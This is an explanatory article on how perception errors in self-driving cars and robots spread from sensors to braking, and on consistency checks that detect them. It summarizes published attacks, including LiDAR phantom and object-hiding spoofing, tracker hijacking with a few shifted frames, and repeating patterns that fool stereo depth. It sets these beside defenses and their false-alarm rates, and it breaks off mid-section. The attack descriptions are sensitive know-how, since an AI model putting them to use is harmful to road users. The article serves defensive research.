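# Detecting and Correcting Perception Errors with Downstream Consistency Checks

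## How a wrong sensor reading becomes a wrong decision

Self-driving cars, delivery robots and many drones depend on learned perception, in which a trained model, usually a neural network, turns raw sensor data into a description of the scene, such as a list of nearby vehicles with their positions and speeds. Other software uses that description to choose a path and control the steering, brakes or rotors. When the description is wrong, a car may brake hard for a vehicle that does not exist or keep driving toward a vehicle the model missed.

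Some perception errors are already present in the sensor data, while others arise when the model misreads accurate data. Both are input-stage errors because they enter before any later module acts. Fog can cause them, and so can someone who forges the signal a sensor receives. Engineers address these errors with consistency checks, which run after the perception model and compare its output with something that should agree with it: the sensor's physics, the model's previous output, a second model, another sensor, or the vehicle's own motion. For example, a car that suddenly appears eight meters ahead fails the check against the previous output.

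How much a downstream consistency check can achieve depends on what happens to an error between the sensor and the brakes. Many errors disappear, but a few grow.

### From a camera frame to the brakes

A car following a van down a city street receives a new set of sensor readings, called a frame, many times a second. The camera produces an image. LiDAR times the reflections of laser pulses to produce a point cloud, which is a set of points in three dimensions. Radar uses reflected radio waves to measure range, direction and speed. It works well in fog and rain but gives a coarser picture than the other two.

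A detector, the learned part of the chain, converts the image into boxes. It places a rectangle around the van, with the label "van" and a confidence score. A LiDAR detector does the same in three dimensions. Cars with several sensors also combine their data, which is called sensor fusion. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describes two designs. Early fusion merges the sensor data before the detector extracts anything from them. Late fusion runs a separate detector for each sensor and then matches the boxes, for instance by treating a LiDAR box and a camera box as one object when they overlap by more than a set threshold.

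Each box from the detector describes a single frame, so a tracker links the boxes over time. It estimates each object's position and velocity, usually with a Kalman filter. For each new frame, it predicts where the object should be from its last position and velocity, finds the box that overlaps best with that prediction, and shifts the estimate part of the way toward that box. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes two thresholds that determine when a track opens and closes. The tracker opens a track only after the object has been detected for 0.2 seconds, or 6 frames at 30 frames a second, which screens out one-off false detections. It closes the track only after 2 seconds, or 60 frames, without a match, so that a few missed detections don't end it.

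A prediction module predicts where each tracked object will be in the near future. The planner selects a path and speed that avoid the predicted positions, and the controller commands the steering, throttle and brakes. A localization module estimates the car's position using satellite positioning, motion sensors and comparison with a map. Drones and small ground robots share most of this layout, but they usually don't track other road users or predict their movements, and drones depend heavily on motion sensors to stay stable.

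Khan and colleagues point out that every module in the chain relies on the one before it being correct. The planner has no independent view of the road, so if the list of detected objects contains a van, it plans as if the van is there.

### Three sources of error

The most ordinary source of wrong readings is unfamiliar or degraded input. Gupta and Passerone (2026) report in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* that detectors tested on KITTI, a standard set of recorded driving scenes, have marked difficulty with bad weather, partly hidden objects and objects at unusual sizes. These unintended errors are the normal conditions under which any check has to work.

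An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model misread it. In one case that Gupta and Passerone collect, a printed patch on the hood of a car hid the car from a widely used detector. In another, sunlight reflected onto a 30 km/h sign led a classifier to output 80 km/h. In both cases the camera recorded what was in front of it, and the error arose in the model.

In a spoofing attack, the attacker forges the signal a sensor receives, so that the sensor reports something that is not there or misses something that is. *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness to sensor hardware, which always responds to some inputs it was not designed to measure. Sometimes the stray input is of the right physical kind but outside the intended range, as when a microphone picks up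 ultrasound. Sometimes it is of another kind, as when sound at the right pitch shakes the tiny moving parts of an accelerometer and the device reports motion. The survey separates attacks that make a measurement useless from attacks that make it plausible but false. A blinded sensor is usually easy to detect, but a plausible false value passes simple validity tests, and consistency checks are meant to catch it.

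In practice, attackers often need to combine spoofing with adversarial examples. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2019) fed recordings of spoofed LiDAR points into Apollo, Baidu's open driving platform. None of their direct attempts made Apollo detect an obstacle. The spoofed points were far fewer than a real vehicle returns and covered a much narrower angle, so the detector ignored them. Later attacks got around this by arranging a small number of spoofed points so that the model would classify them as a car.

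The type of attack determines what evidence a defender has left. If a sticker hides a car from a camera-based detector, the LiDAR still measures the car. If forged laser pulses make a nonexistent car appear in the LiDAR data, the camera image still shows an empty road.

### What spoofing does to each sensor

Light aimed at a camera or projected onto the scene adds shapes and colors to the image or washes out real ones. Sound can blur the image by disturbing the mechanism that stabilizes the lens. Ambient light and distance limit most of these attacks.

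An attacker can send a LiDAR forged pulses that imitate reflections, adding a ghost vehicle or erasing a real one. The attacker can control only a limited number of points within a narrow angle, and newer units vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognizable fingerprint. These measures help but do not stop every attack. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues moved the experiments from controlled settings to vehicles at high speed and long distance, and designed an attack that removes objects even from the output of LiDARs with fingerprinted pulses.

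Forged radar waveforms can create an object, hide one, or shift its apparent distance or angle. Radar supports automatic emergency braking and blind-spot warning, so these errors can directly affect braking. Attacks on satellite positioning can work more slowly. The forged signal starts out aligned with the genuine one, gradually overpowers it, and then shifts the computed position without a sudden jump. Environmental noise usually limits the attacker's accuracy to a few meters, and vehicles that also use motion sensors and LiDAR for localization are harder to misdirect.

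Errors can form even earlier, inside the camera. Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession, short ones for bright areas and long ones for shadows, and merge them into one image. Merging assumes that the light stays steady between exposures. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr et al., September 2026) broke that assumption with pulsed light, which reached some exposures more than others. Half the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and a third from a home-security camera lost at least 80% of their brightness compared with recordings under steady light, while several other cameras produced images that were too bright. Images from a camera that does not merge exposures also darkened at times, though rarely as much, so strong light alone explains part of the effect.

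The same team then tested a parked car running OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. In 23% of the frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness, and the display showed neither the green planned path nor the red blocked path that had appeared without the pulses. This result falls far short of showing that the pulses could cause a crash, because the researchers did not test object detection, planning or control. The light was also only three meters from the camera. In simulation, the effect fell off sharply beyond about ten meters and was slight in daylight. The pulses would not have affected radar or LiDAR.

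### Detection, identification, correction, recovery

Claims about defenses often conflate four tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. Detection means noticing that something is wrong. Identification means finding which component or reading is at fault. Correction means replacing the wrong value with one close to the truth. Recovery means returning the vehicle to safe operation, with or without correcting the value.

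The pulsed-light experiments illustrate how a system can detect a problem but misidentify its cause. In all ten trials, the home-security camera switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp, which it never did in the trials with steady light or randomly timed flashes. In a sense the camera had detected a problem, since its picture was too dark. But the scene was receiving extra light, and the picture was dark because of a fault in merging the exposures.

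Domeke and colleagues also built a defense that computes a brightness statistic for each exposure and compares it with clean or recent reference values. When one exposure deviates too far, the software discards it and rebuilds the image from the rest. In 756 simulated night scenes, it flagged the corrupted exposure every time, so it both detected the error and identified its source. It only partly corrected the image, because two exposures contain less information than three. The median brightness error fell from about 60% to about 13%. The test was also lenient, since it corrupted only one exposure at a time, always the long one. The prototype took about 109 milliseconds per image, longer than the 100 milliseconds available to a system that runs at 10 frames a second.

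That experiment does not include recovery, such as slowing down, switching to another sensor or pulling onto the shoulder. A car can do any of these even if the alarm doesn't identify which sensor failed, though this caution becomes disruptive if alarms are frequent.

### Which errors survive the pipeline

*SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most systematic account of how errors spread through a vehicle's software. It surveys 121 papers on attacks and defenses for cars, ground robots and drones. For each attack, two experts independently drew a graph and then resolved their differences. The nodes are errors, such as a false LiDAR detection or a planning error, and each link is labeled with the conditions under which one error causes the next. Each error is described by several attributes, two of which matter most.

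| Attribute | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: how closely the attacker controls the error | No control over the error | A targeted error, with considerable uncertainty | Precise and reliable control |
| Continuity: how steadily the error persists | A single frame | Several frames, but with gaps | Every frame, reliably |

In the real world, weather, lighting, imperfect aim and ignorance of the victim's exact software reduce both the precision and the continuity of an attack. Zhang and colleagues rate continuity as medium at best when an attack succeeds in under 90% of frames. Under another of their rules, tracking can raise continuity from medium to high. The two thresholds explain how a component meant to filter out errors can have this effect.

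Suppose an attack makes a phantom car appear in 90% of frames, and treat the frames as independent. The tracker with the settings above requires six detections in a row, and the attack has about a 50% chance of producing them in any given six frames. It will almost certainly succeed within a second or two. The tracker then fills in the frames where the phantom is missing, so the output has no gaps as long as there is one matching detection every two seconds. Now suppose the attack hides a real car with the same 90% success rate. To delete an existing track, it must succeed in 60 consecutive frames, which has a probability of about 0.2%. Even at 98% per frame, the probability is only about 30%, which fits the conclusion of Jia and colleagues that attacks blindly targeting the detector need a success rate above 98% to affect tracking. The same tracker therefore suppresses brief errors, prolongs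 errors that last long enough to become tracks, and makes hiding a real object much harder than creating a phantom.

An attacker can get past this filter by altering very few frames. Jia and colleagues studied attacks that shift a car's detection box slightly to one side instead of removing it. The shifted box still overlaps the forecast, so the tracker accepts it, and the Kalman filter estimates a sideways velocity that the real car does not have. By the time the detections return to normal, the track has moved too far to match them. The false track can persist for up to two seconds, and the real car has no track until it has been detected for another 0.2 seconds. On 20 video clips from a public driving dataset, the attack needed two to three altered frames on average. With three frames it succeeded nearly every time, compared with at most 25% for attacks that only targeted detection. The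 sample was small and the tests used a camera-only pipeline, but the mechanism follows from the tracker's design.

Prediction can also enlarge an error when the false object appears to move. Zhang and colleagues use the example of a ghost vehicle created by LiDAR spoofing. A ghost right in front of the car would trigger hard braking, but forging one less than five meters from a modern LiDAR remains difficult because a real object that close returns a dense cloud of points. A moving ghost at medium range is more feasible. If it persists over enough frames to acquire a track, the prediction module extrapolates its false motion. For example, a ghost 30 meters ahead in the next lane might seem to drift toward the car's lane at one meter per second. The module predicts that in three seconds the ghost will have moved three meters sideways into the car's lane, and the planner brakes to avoid it.

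Under the survey's rules, an error can corrupt prediction only if it has high continuity and changes over time. Earlier work on prediction attacks found that sustaining an error over six frames was substantially harder than causing it in one. Real software can make these attacks harder still. Apollo smooths trajectories before it predicts from them and may skip prediction for objects that barely move. An attack that makes a parked car seem about to pull out, which works against a research pipeline, would therefore probably fail against Apollo.

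Errors in the vehicle's estimate of its own position spread differently. Detection, prediction and planning all use that estimate to place other objects on the map, so one error displaces all of them at once. In a proof of concept on recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues shifted the estimated position by less than a meter. Although the camera and detector had made no mistakes, the predictor then forecast another vehicle accelerating toward the car.

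The survey's graphs record expert judgment about which links are plausible, but give no probabilities. Nearly all of the 15 specialists who reviewed the graphs approved of how they represent paths and assumptions, but only 53% thought the treatment of uncertainty was sufficient. The survey also leaves out end-to-end driving systems, in which one large network maps sensor data more or less directly to driving actions. Such a system may have no explicit list of tracked objects, in which case many of the checks that compare one list with another couldn't be used.

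### Most attacks have never met a second sensor

The survey's main table lists 59 attacks on object detection or localization, only 4 of which the original researchers had tested against sensor fusion. Khan and colleagues similarly found that most of their 48 studies treat the camera, LiDAR or radar in isolation and only a few examine fusion. The two surveys draw on much the same literature, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

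The figure means that many published attack success rates describe a car with one sensor. An object erased from the LiDAR data may still be in the camera image, and the fused list will then contain it. Nobody knows how most of the other 55 attacks would affect a car that fuses data from several sensors. Some could still cause harm, because some fusion software lets one sensor's data override the others', and researchers have built attacks that exploit this or corrupt the data from two sensors at once.

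Tests on complete products suggest that the gap can be wide. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) took attacks that hide traffic signs from academic models and tried them on four car models from best-selling brands. In 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, the attack had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. However, the attack worked every time in the other two combinations, so the low average understates the risk for the affected car.

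Memory seems to be part of the explanation. Once these cars recognize a sign, they remember it until they have passed it, however long that takes. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car might recognize it, while an attack that fakes a sign needs to succeed only once. This is a stronger form of the tracker's asymmetry. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to account for this, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even for an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

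Claims about defenses have the same problem. A check might catch 90 of 100 single-sensor attacks in a car whose fusion software would have stopped 80 of them anyway, so the check matters only for the other 20. If the 10 attacks it misses are all among those 20, its useful detection rate is 50%, even though the published rate is 90%. A check may also do better on the dangerous attacks than on the rest. An evaluation without fusion cannot distinguish the two cases.

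### The arithmetic of false alarms

Two rates summarize a check's performance. The true positive rate is the share of bad inputs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good inputs that it flags. Papers usually report both per frame or per scene, but a rate that looks small on that scale can be unworkable on the road.

A car that processes 10 frames a second processes 36,000 an hour. If a check has a 5% false positive rate per frame, it raises 1,800 false alarms in that time, or one every two seconds. Even if it also flags all 30 bad frames from a real three-second attack, fewer than 2% of the hour's alarms are genuine. The car could not brake for every alarm, and a human supervisor would stop paying attention to them.

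A test with no false alarms does not remove the worry either. The exposure-rejection defense described above had a false rejection rate of zero. But zero false alarms in, say, 756 good frames would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of about 0.4%, or roughly 140 false alarms an hour on the road.

The common remedy is to act only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms are independent from frame to frame, the probability of three in a row is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 1 in 8,000, and the number of false alarms per hour drops from well over a thousand to about four. Requiring five in a row reduces this to about one false alarm every four days of continuous driving.

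However, frames a tenth of a second apart are not independent, because they show nearly the same scene. If a wet patch of road or an oddly shaped trailer triggers the check once, it will probably do so again in the next frame. The table compares independent false alarms with false alarms that come in streaks, where each has an 80% chance of being followed by another. In both cases, the overall rate is still 5% of good frames. The 80% is illustrative, and the real figure depends on the check and the road.

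| Alarms in a row required | False alarm episodes per hour, independent frames | False alarm episodes per hour, errors in streaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,710 | 360 |
| 3 | about 4 | about 230 |
| 5 | about 0.01 | about 150 |

When false alarms come in streaks, requiring five alarms in a row instead of one reduces the number of episodes by little more than half, compared with a factor of more than 100,000 if the alarms are independent. A developer who measures the false positive rate on shuffled single images and then multiplies will get the numbers in the middle column, but the car will actually experience those in the right-hand column. The developer can only detect this difference with long, unbroken recordings.

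Waiting for repeated alarms also delays the response. At 50 km/h, a car travels 5.6 meters between the first alarm and the fifth. An error that lasts for fewer frames than the rule requires never triggers the rule, however clearly each frame fails the check. The shifted-box attack on trackers needed two or three frames on average, but its effects on the track lasted up to two seconds after the last altered frame.

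Jia and colleagues did not design that attack to evade an alarm rule, but someone who knew the rule could design one that does. An attack designed to pass a known check is called an adaptive attack. A true positive rate measured on a fixed set of attacks may not hold for later ones, because an attacker who has read about the check can choose a different attack. A rate measured on foggy scenes should still hold for similar fog next year, since weather does not respond to the check.

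## Checking detections against geometry and the physics of the sensor

A LiDAR pulse stops at the first solid surface it meets. A real car therefore blocks pulses from reaching the space inside and behind it, leaving an empty region in the point cloud, much like a shadow. A phantom car made of a few dozen forged points blocks almost no pulses. Software can test for this difference with a single frame from one sensor.

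### Why detectors accept sparse phantoms

A car 5 to 8 meters ahead returns about 2,000 lidar points, yet 60 well-placed forged points were enough to make Apollo report one. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, traced this to two ordinary situations in which a real car returns few points, when it is far away and when another vehicle hides most of it. A useful detector has to recognize cars in both situations. The team moved the points of 100 partly hidden cars and 100 distant ones from KITTI to a spot just ahead of the sensor, with nothing in between. Three detectors of different designs reported a car every time, and their confidence barely changed.

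These detections make no physical sense, because a fully exposed car at that distance cannot return so few points. The detectors had learned what a partly visible car looks like, but not that something has to be hiding the rest of it. Phantoms that exploited this gap fooled the detectors about 80% of the time, using at most 200 forged points within a 10° angle, the limit of what the team's equipment could reliably produce. Adding phantoms to the training data only lowered the success rate from 84% to 70% on one detector and from 88% to 80% on another, and it reduced accuracy on the hardest real cars by more than 10%.

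### Counting the pulses a car should block

Sun and colleagues built CARLO, a check that takes the detector's boxes and the raw point cloud as input and needs no retraining. For each box, a fast first test computes what share of the pulses aimed at the box came back from behind it.

Suppose a LiDAR 1.8 meters above the road fires a pulse every 0.1° horizontally, on lines 0.4° apart. A car 1.8 meters wide, 1.5 meters tall and 4.2 meters long is ahead, with its rear 10 meters away. The rear spans about 10.3° horizontally and 8.5° vertically, so roughly 103 × 21, or 2,160, pulses hit it. Without the car, about a third of those pulses would hit the road where it stood, and the other two thirds, about 1,440, would land farther away. A LiDAR normally records only the strongest return from each pulse, so each forged point replaces one genuine return.

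| What is in the box | Points on its surface | Points behind the box | Share behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | 2,160 | 0 | 0% |
| Phantom of 60 points | 60 | 1,400 | 65% |
| Phantom of 200 points | 200 | about 1,310 | 61% |
| Phantom of 1,500 points | 1,500 | 440 | 20% |

The example assumes that every pulse returns and that the attacker spreads the forged points evenly, but real data are messier. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) counted an average of 2,040 points per labeled car at 5 to 10 meters in KITTI and 865 at 10 to 15 meters, including partly hidden cars. Some pulses also pass through windows, and returns from the road make the count even less precise. When Sun and colleagues allowed for slightly misplaced boxes, the shares for real cars and phantoms overlapped.

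CARLO therefore uses two thresholds. It accepts a box if the share behind it is lower than for any phantom in the calibration data, and rejects it if the share is higher than for any real car. Boxes in between go to a slower test, which divides the box into 25-centimeter cells and traces each pulse from the sensor to the point where it stopped. Any cell that a pulse crossed must have been empty, and the test measures the share of these cells in the box.

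This second test separates the two cases much better. In the example, the rear face of the box is about 7 cells wide and 6 high, so around 50 pulses enter through each cell. An attacker with 200 points can stop only about 5 of those 50, while a real car stops nearly all of them. A single pulse that gets through is enough to mark a cell as free. The free-space shares of KITTI cars and 600 simulated phantoms did not overlap even when the boxes were misplaced, so the team set the threshold midway between the highest value for a real car and the lowest for a phantom.

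Tracing the pulses takes about 100 milliseconds per vehicle, compared with 5 for the first test. Because few boxes need the slow test, the average is about 8.5 milliseconds.

### How well the check held up

CARLO reduced the phantoms' average success rate from about 80% to 5.5%. For phantoms made with the full 200 points, the rate fell from over 95% to below 9.5%. Most of the remaining successes came from boxes that fit the phantom badly.

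At least 99.5% of the vehicles that CARLO flagged were phantoms, but that figure depends on every test scene having contained one. It implies about one wrongly flagged vehicle for every 200 phantoms caught, or roughly one for every 200 scenes. At that rate, a car processing 10 frames a second with no attacker nearby would wrongly flag a real vehicle about 180 times an hour. All the wrongly flagged vehicles were at least 40 meters away, and Sun and colleagues concluded that the errors would not affect immediate driving. That is reasonable in a city, but a car at 100 km/h covers 40 meters in less than 1.5 seconds.

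The team also tested an adaptive attack. An attacker with few points can barely change the free space, so the team instead tried to make the detector draw a smaller box, which would lower the share of free cells. The attack failed, but the test was narrow because it only allowed rotating and shifting the forged points as a group, which hardly changed the size of the box. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. They also expect the check to stop working once an attacker can place around 1,500 points, and consider emergency braking the safer response in that case.

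CARLO was also designed and tested only for vehicles. Hau and colleagues reimplemented it and found that it could not reliably separate real pedestrians from forged ones. The share of points behind the box overlapped widely between the two groups. The free-space share was zero for most pedestrians, both with all their points and with only 60, because a pedestrian's box is too small to contain much free space. This is a serious gap because pedestrians and cyclists make up more than 30% of the objects in KITTI and take fewer points to forge than vehicles do.

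### Building the same physics into the detector

Sun and colleagues also tried to train a detector to use occlusion directly. Their design, sequential view fusion, first flattens the point cloud into a picture from the sensor's position. In this front view, a hidden car appears next to whatever hides it, while a phantom's points are scattered among returns from much farther away. One network estimates the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle. A normal 3D detector then receives the points and their scores and applies its usual confidence threshold.

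Two existing designs that processed the front view and the 3D view side by side were as easy to fool as detectors without a front view, because the 3D features dominated the result. Processing the views in sequence instead reduced the average attack success rate to 2.3%. In an adaptive attack aimed at the first network in the sequence, the forged points' average score stayed below 0.2, while points on real vehicles averaged 0.73.

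This protection requires retraining, and it made the detectors slightly less accurate. On KITTI cars of moderate difficulty, average precision, a standard measure of detector accuracy, fell from 76.9% to 74.1% for one detector and from 78.6% to 76.6% for the other. Whether the protection is worth this loss depends on how common attacks are, since the lower accuracy affects every drive.

### Checking the shadow

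Hau and colleagues' Shadow-Catcher also covers pedestrians and cyclists. It checks for a shadow on the ground behind an object instead of checking the space inside the object's box. The researchers first examined 120 KITTI scenes by hand and found a recognizable shadow for 597 of 607 objects.

The check takes the detector's boxes and the point cloud, and draws lines from the LiDAR past the outermost corners of each box to find the sides of the expected shadow. Its length follows from similar triangles:

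*shadow length = distance × object height / (LiDAR height − object height)*

A child 1.2 meters tall, standing 10 meters from a LiDAR mounted at 1.8 meters, should cast a shadow 10 × 1.2 / (1.8 − 1.2) = 20 meters long. Shadow-Catcher examines only the first 20 centimeters above the ground in this region, which excludes tree branches and signs.

A real shadow often contains a few stray points, so the check weights each point by its position. Points just behind the object and near the shadow's center line count most, because no pulse should reach that area. Points near the edges count little, because a slightly oversized box can explain them. The check averages the weights, rescales the result to between 0 and 1, and flags any object whose anomaly score is above 0.2.

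Hau and colleagues placed phantom cars, pedestrians and cyclists 5 to 8 meters ahead in 600 scenes. They supplied the bounding boxes themselves, so every phantom counted as detected before their check, Shadow-Catcher, ran. Shadow-Catcher flagged 94% of the phantoms. It also flagged 6.9% of real objects, mostly because something taller behind them returned points inside the expected shadow. The hand-labeled scenes contained about five objects each, so if the errors were independent, about 30% of ordinary frames would contain at least one false alarm. The check took 3 to 6 milliseconds on average for a real object and 17 to 20 for a phantom.

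False alarms would be especially dangerous if the software deleted every object that failed the check. An attacker could then make a real pedestrian disappear by planting points in the pedestrian's shadow. Because the anomaly score is an average, a single point in the right place could be enough. Shadow-Catcher therefore has a second stage that examines how points cluster in a suspicious shadow. Behind a phantom, the sensor still receives ground returns, which form many dense clusters, while a few planted points form hardly any. An attacker would need at least 200 points to make a typical real shadow look like a phantom's. Hau and colleagues call this robust, but they also assume an attacker can produce 200 points, so there is no safety margin.

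The bigger limitation is range. A real car 20 to 25 meters away returns only 208 points on average, so an attacker with 200 points can forge one at full density, and the forged points remove enough genuine returns to leave a convincing shadow. Hau and colleagues say their check is reliable up to 10 meters. A ghost that drifts toward the car's lane from 30 meters ahead is well outside that range. LiDARs with more lines extend the range, and randomized pulses make points harder for an attacker to place, but comparing several frames is an easier way to catch an unrealistic drift.

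### Hidden objects leave no box to test

Both CARLO and Shadow-Catcher begin with a box from the detector. If an attack hides a real car, there is no box, so neither check runs.

In *You Can't See Me*, Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2022) used forged pulses to make a LiDAR and its software discard genuine returns from a chosen direction. The attack affected an angle of up to 45°, while the phantom checks assume 10°, although erasing part of a scene takes much less control than forging a car in it. When the attack removed all of an object's points, it succeeded against CARLO every time.

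CARLO even made hiding objects slightly easier. To hide a pedestrian from the detector alone, the attack had to erase points across an average of 3.3°, but with CARLO running, 2.7° was enough. For vehicles, the angle fell from 8.8° to 8.0°. A real object that has lost most of its points looks like a sparse phantom, so CARLO sometimes discarded objects that the detector had still found.

*Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau, Demetriou and Lupu, 2022) reverses the shadow check, starting from shadows to find objects that the detector missed. The method looks for empty patches of ground in an area 10 meters wide and 30 meters long, traces the pulses back toward the LiDAR, and looks for points along the way that don't belong to any known box. Such points suggest a missed obstacle. The method matched 98.4% of 10,426 labeled objects to their shadows,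 and its distance estimates were off by 1.8 meters on average.

The search was much slower and less selective than a check on a known box, taking 36.5 seconds per scene with a reported false positive rate of 11.9%. Many false positives were road dividers and traffic lights, which are real obstacles that KITTI doesn't label. Hau and colleagues did not test the method against an attacker who also fills in the shadow. They simulated hidden objects by deleting labels, which left all the objects' points in place.

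The method failed when that last assumption did not hold. Cao and colleagues ran it on 80 scenes in which their attack had erased every point of an object, and it detected none of them. The shadows remained, but the points the method expects to find in front of them were gone.

Cao and colleagues proposed two alternatives. The first raises an alarm when a large shadow has no detected object to explain it. It caught 91.2% of the attacks but also flagged 17.5% of normal scenes. The second sorts all the points by horizontal direction and raises an alarm if any gap between neighboring points is wider than 1°. It caught all 3,000 simulated attacks and all 611 recorded ones. It raised false alarms in 0.02% of about 7,500 normal scenes, which would be around 7 an hour at 10 scans a second. It takes about 8 milliseconds and also gives the direction of the attack, but it can't identify what is hidden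 in the gap.

The gap check works so well because this attack leaves an obvious gap. It would not detect a phantom, or a car that an attacker hides by adding confusing points around it. A sticker or an odd-shaped object that fools the detector also leaves no gap, but the car's own points usually remain, so the slower shadow search can still help.

Trackers make an established car hard to hide but can prolong a phantom, which geometric checks can reject in its first frame. The two together can still miss an object that an attack hides from the moment it comes into range, because the object never gets a box or a track.

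### Stereo cameras and repeating patterns

A stereo camera can put a real, visible object at the wrong distance. It has two lenses side by side, and a nearby object shifts more between the two images than a distant one. This shift, called the disparity, determines the depth. Keselman (2017) gives the formula for Intel's RealSense cameras:

*depth = focal length in pixels × distance between the lenses / disparity in pixels*

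To find the disparity, software searches the right image for the patch most similar to a small patch of the left one. With a repeating pattern, several patches look almost the same. If the focal length is 700 pixels and the lenses are 12 centimeters apart, an object 10 meters away has a disparity of 8.4 pixels. If the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels and the software matches a neighboring stripe, the disparity becomes 12.4 or 4.4 pixels, and the object appears to be 6.8 or 19.1 meters away. The error is larger in the far direction because depth is inversely proportional to disparity.

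Stereo cameras can report false depth without any attacker. The camera maker RealSense lists poles, vertical blinds, ceiling pipes and small floor tiles among the causes. Attackers have exploited the same weakness in stereo matching for years. *DoubleStar* (2021) showed that stereo software could mistake two separate spots of glare for a single nearby obstacle. *DepthVanish*, by Xing, Cao and colleagues, studied repeated textures that mislead depth estimation and found that simple versions that worked in digital tests did poorly as physical patches.

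Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, gained much finer control with simple repeating patterns. They trace the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated, since both can affect which match the software picks. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 meters farther away or 12 meters closer. Two standard matching algorithms, three learned depth models and a model that combines stereo with LiDAR had similar weaknesses. In a driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test where a checkerboard-like pattern on the back of a vehicle made part of the vehicle seem closer than it was.

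Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that state-of-the-art defenses did not work against these patterns. One likely reason is that the object is real and solid and its stripes are ordinary, so checks for phantoms or strange textures find nothing wrong. One common stereo test repeats the match from right to left and discards any result that disagrees, but with a repeating pattern, both directions can give the same wrong match. The finished depth map also doesn't show that another match was almost as good.

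Their defense therefore uses the similarity scores from the matching step. On an ordinary surface, one candidate usually scores clearly higher than the rest, while a repeating pattern produces several near-ties. The software detects these near-ties and suppresses the wrong depth. Learned models may not compare patches explicitly, so the researchers modified them to respond differently to repeated patterns.

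If an ordinary fence triggered the alarm, the alarm would still be justified, because the fence's depth is ambiguous even without an attack. But a near-tie alone doesn't show which candidate is right. To correct the depth, the software needs more information, such as the plain surface around the pattern, and it may have none if the pattern fills the view.

Stereo cameras can also miss objects entirely. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) designed a camouflage texture that covers a whole vehicle and makes stereo models blend it into the background. If the attack works, the depth map shows no obstacle where the vehicle stands, so a check that starts from detected obstacles won't examine it.

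## Checking detections against their own history

A real car eight meters ahead was also there, or close by, a tenth of a second ago. A phantom detection has no such history unless the attacker forges one. Trackers already use an object's past to smooth its position, but they accept any new detection that lasts long enough. A history check is stricter because it compares each detection with what earlier frames predict and raises an alarm when the two disagree.

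### Predicting where each object should be

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes 3D-TC2, which checks LiDAR detections against earlier point clouds. A network called MotionNet uses the previous 20 point clouds to predict a top-down map of the current scene, with each small cell labeled as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian, other or background. An ordinary detector draws labeled boxes around the objects in the current point cloud. 3D-TC2 flattens these boxes onto the map and flags an object if the most common cell label inside its box differs from the detector's label.

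Suppose the detector reports a car whose box covers 100 cells. If the car is real and has been in view, about 80 of those cells should be labeled "vehicle". If it is a false detection that has just appeared, the earlier frames showed bare road there, so most of the cells are labeled "background" and the check flags the box.

Chengzeng You and colleagues inserted phantoms about eight meters ahead of the vehicle in 362 frames from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings. They scored their check, 3D-TC2, only on phantoms that had fooled the detector. It flagged 348 of 353 phantom cars with one detector and 343 of 349 with another, just over 98% in both cases. It flagged only 57% and 47% of phantom pedestrians, because MotionNet often mislabels small objects.

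The check also caught 95% of phantom cyclists with the first detector, but this probably doesn't show that it can tell them from real ones. In clean recordings, MotionNet labeled only about 1% of the cells inside nearby cyclists' boxes as bicycle, so a check that flags every such mismatch would flag most real cyclists too.

### Comparing points instead of boxes

In *ADoPT*, Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023) found that 3D-TC2 flagged about 20% of clean frames, which would be 7,200 false alarms an hour at 10 frames a second. They also tested CARLO, the occlusion check that had done so well on KITTI. On nuScenes, it flagged 47% of clean frames and about 48% of frames with dense phantoms, no better than chance. Two of the researchers had helped build CARLO, so this finding did not come solely from a rival team. Cho and colleagues blame this result on detectors that draw loose boxes or miss small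 objects. The nuScenes LiDAR also has 32 lines, half as many as KITTI's, which leaves fewer pulses to count.

ADoPT works directly on the points instead of on boxes. It takes the last 10 frames, or one second of driving, and estimates how each point moved from one frame to the next. It then shifts the old points to where they should be now, adds the newly measured points and groups neighboring points into clusters. A real car's cluster contains both old and new points, so ADoPT counts a cluster with only new points as evidence of an attack.

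The hard part is estimating the motion while a phantom is in the scene. A standard method moves the old points to wherever they best fit the new frame. This can drag points from real objects toward the phantom and give it a past it never had. ADoPT therefore looks for the motion that minimizes

*mismatch between shifted old points and new points + 2 × disagreement in motion within each cluster*

The second term makes it costly to pull a few points away from the object they belong to.

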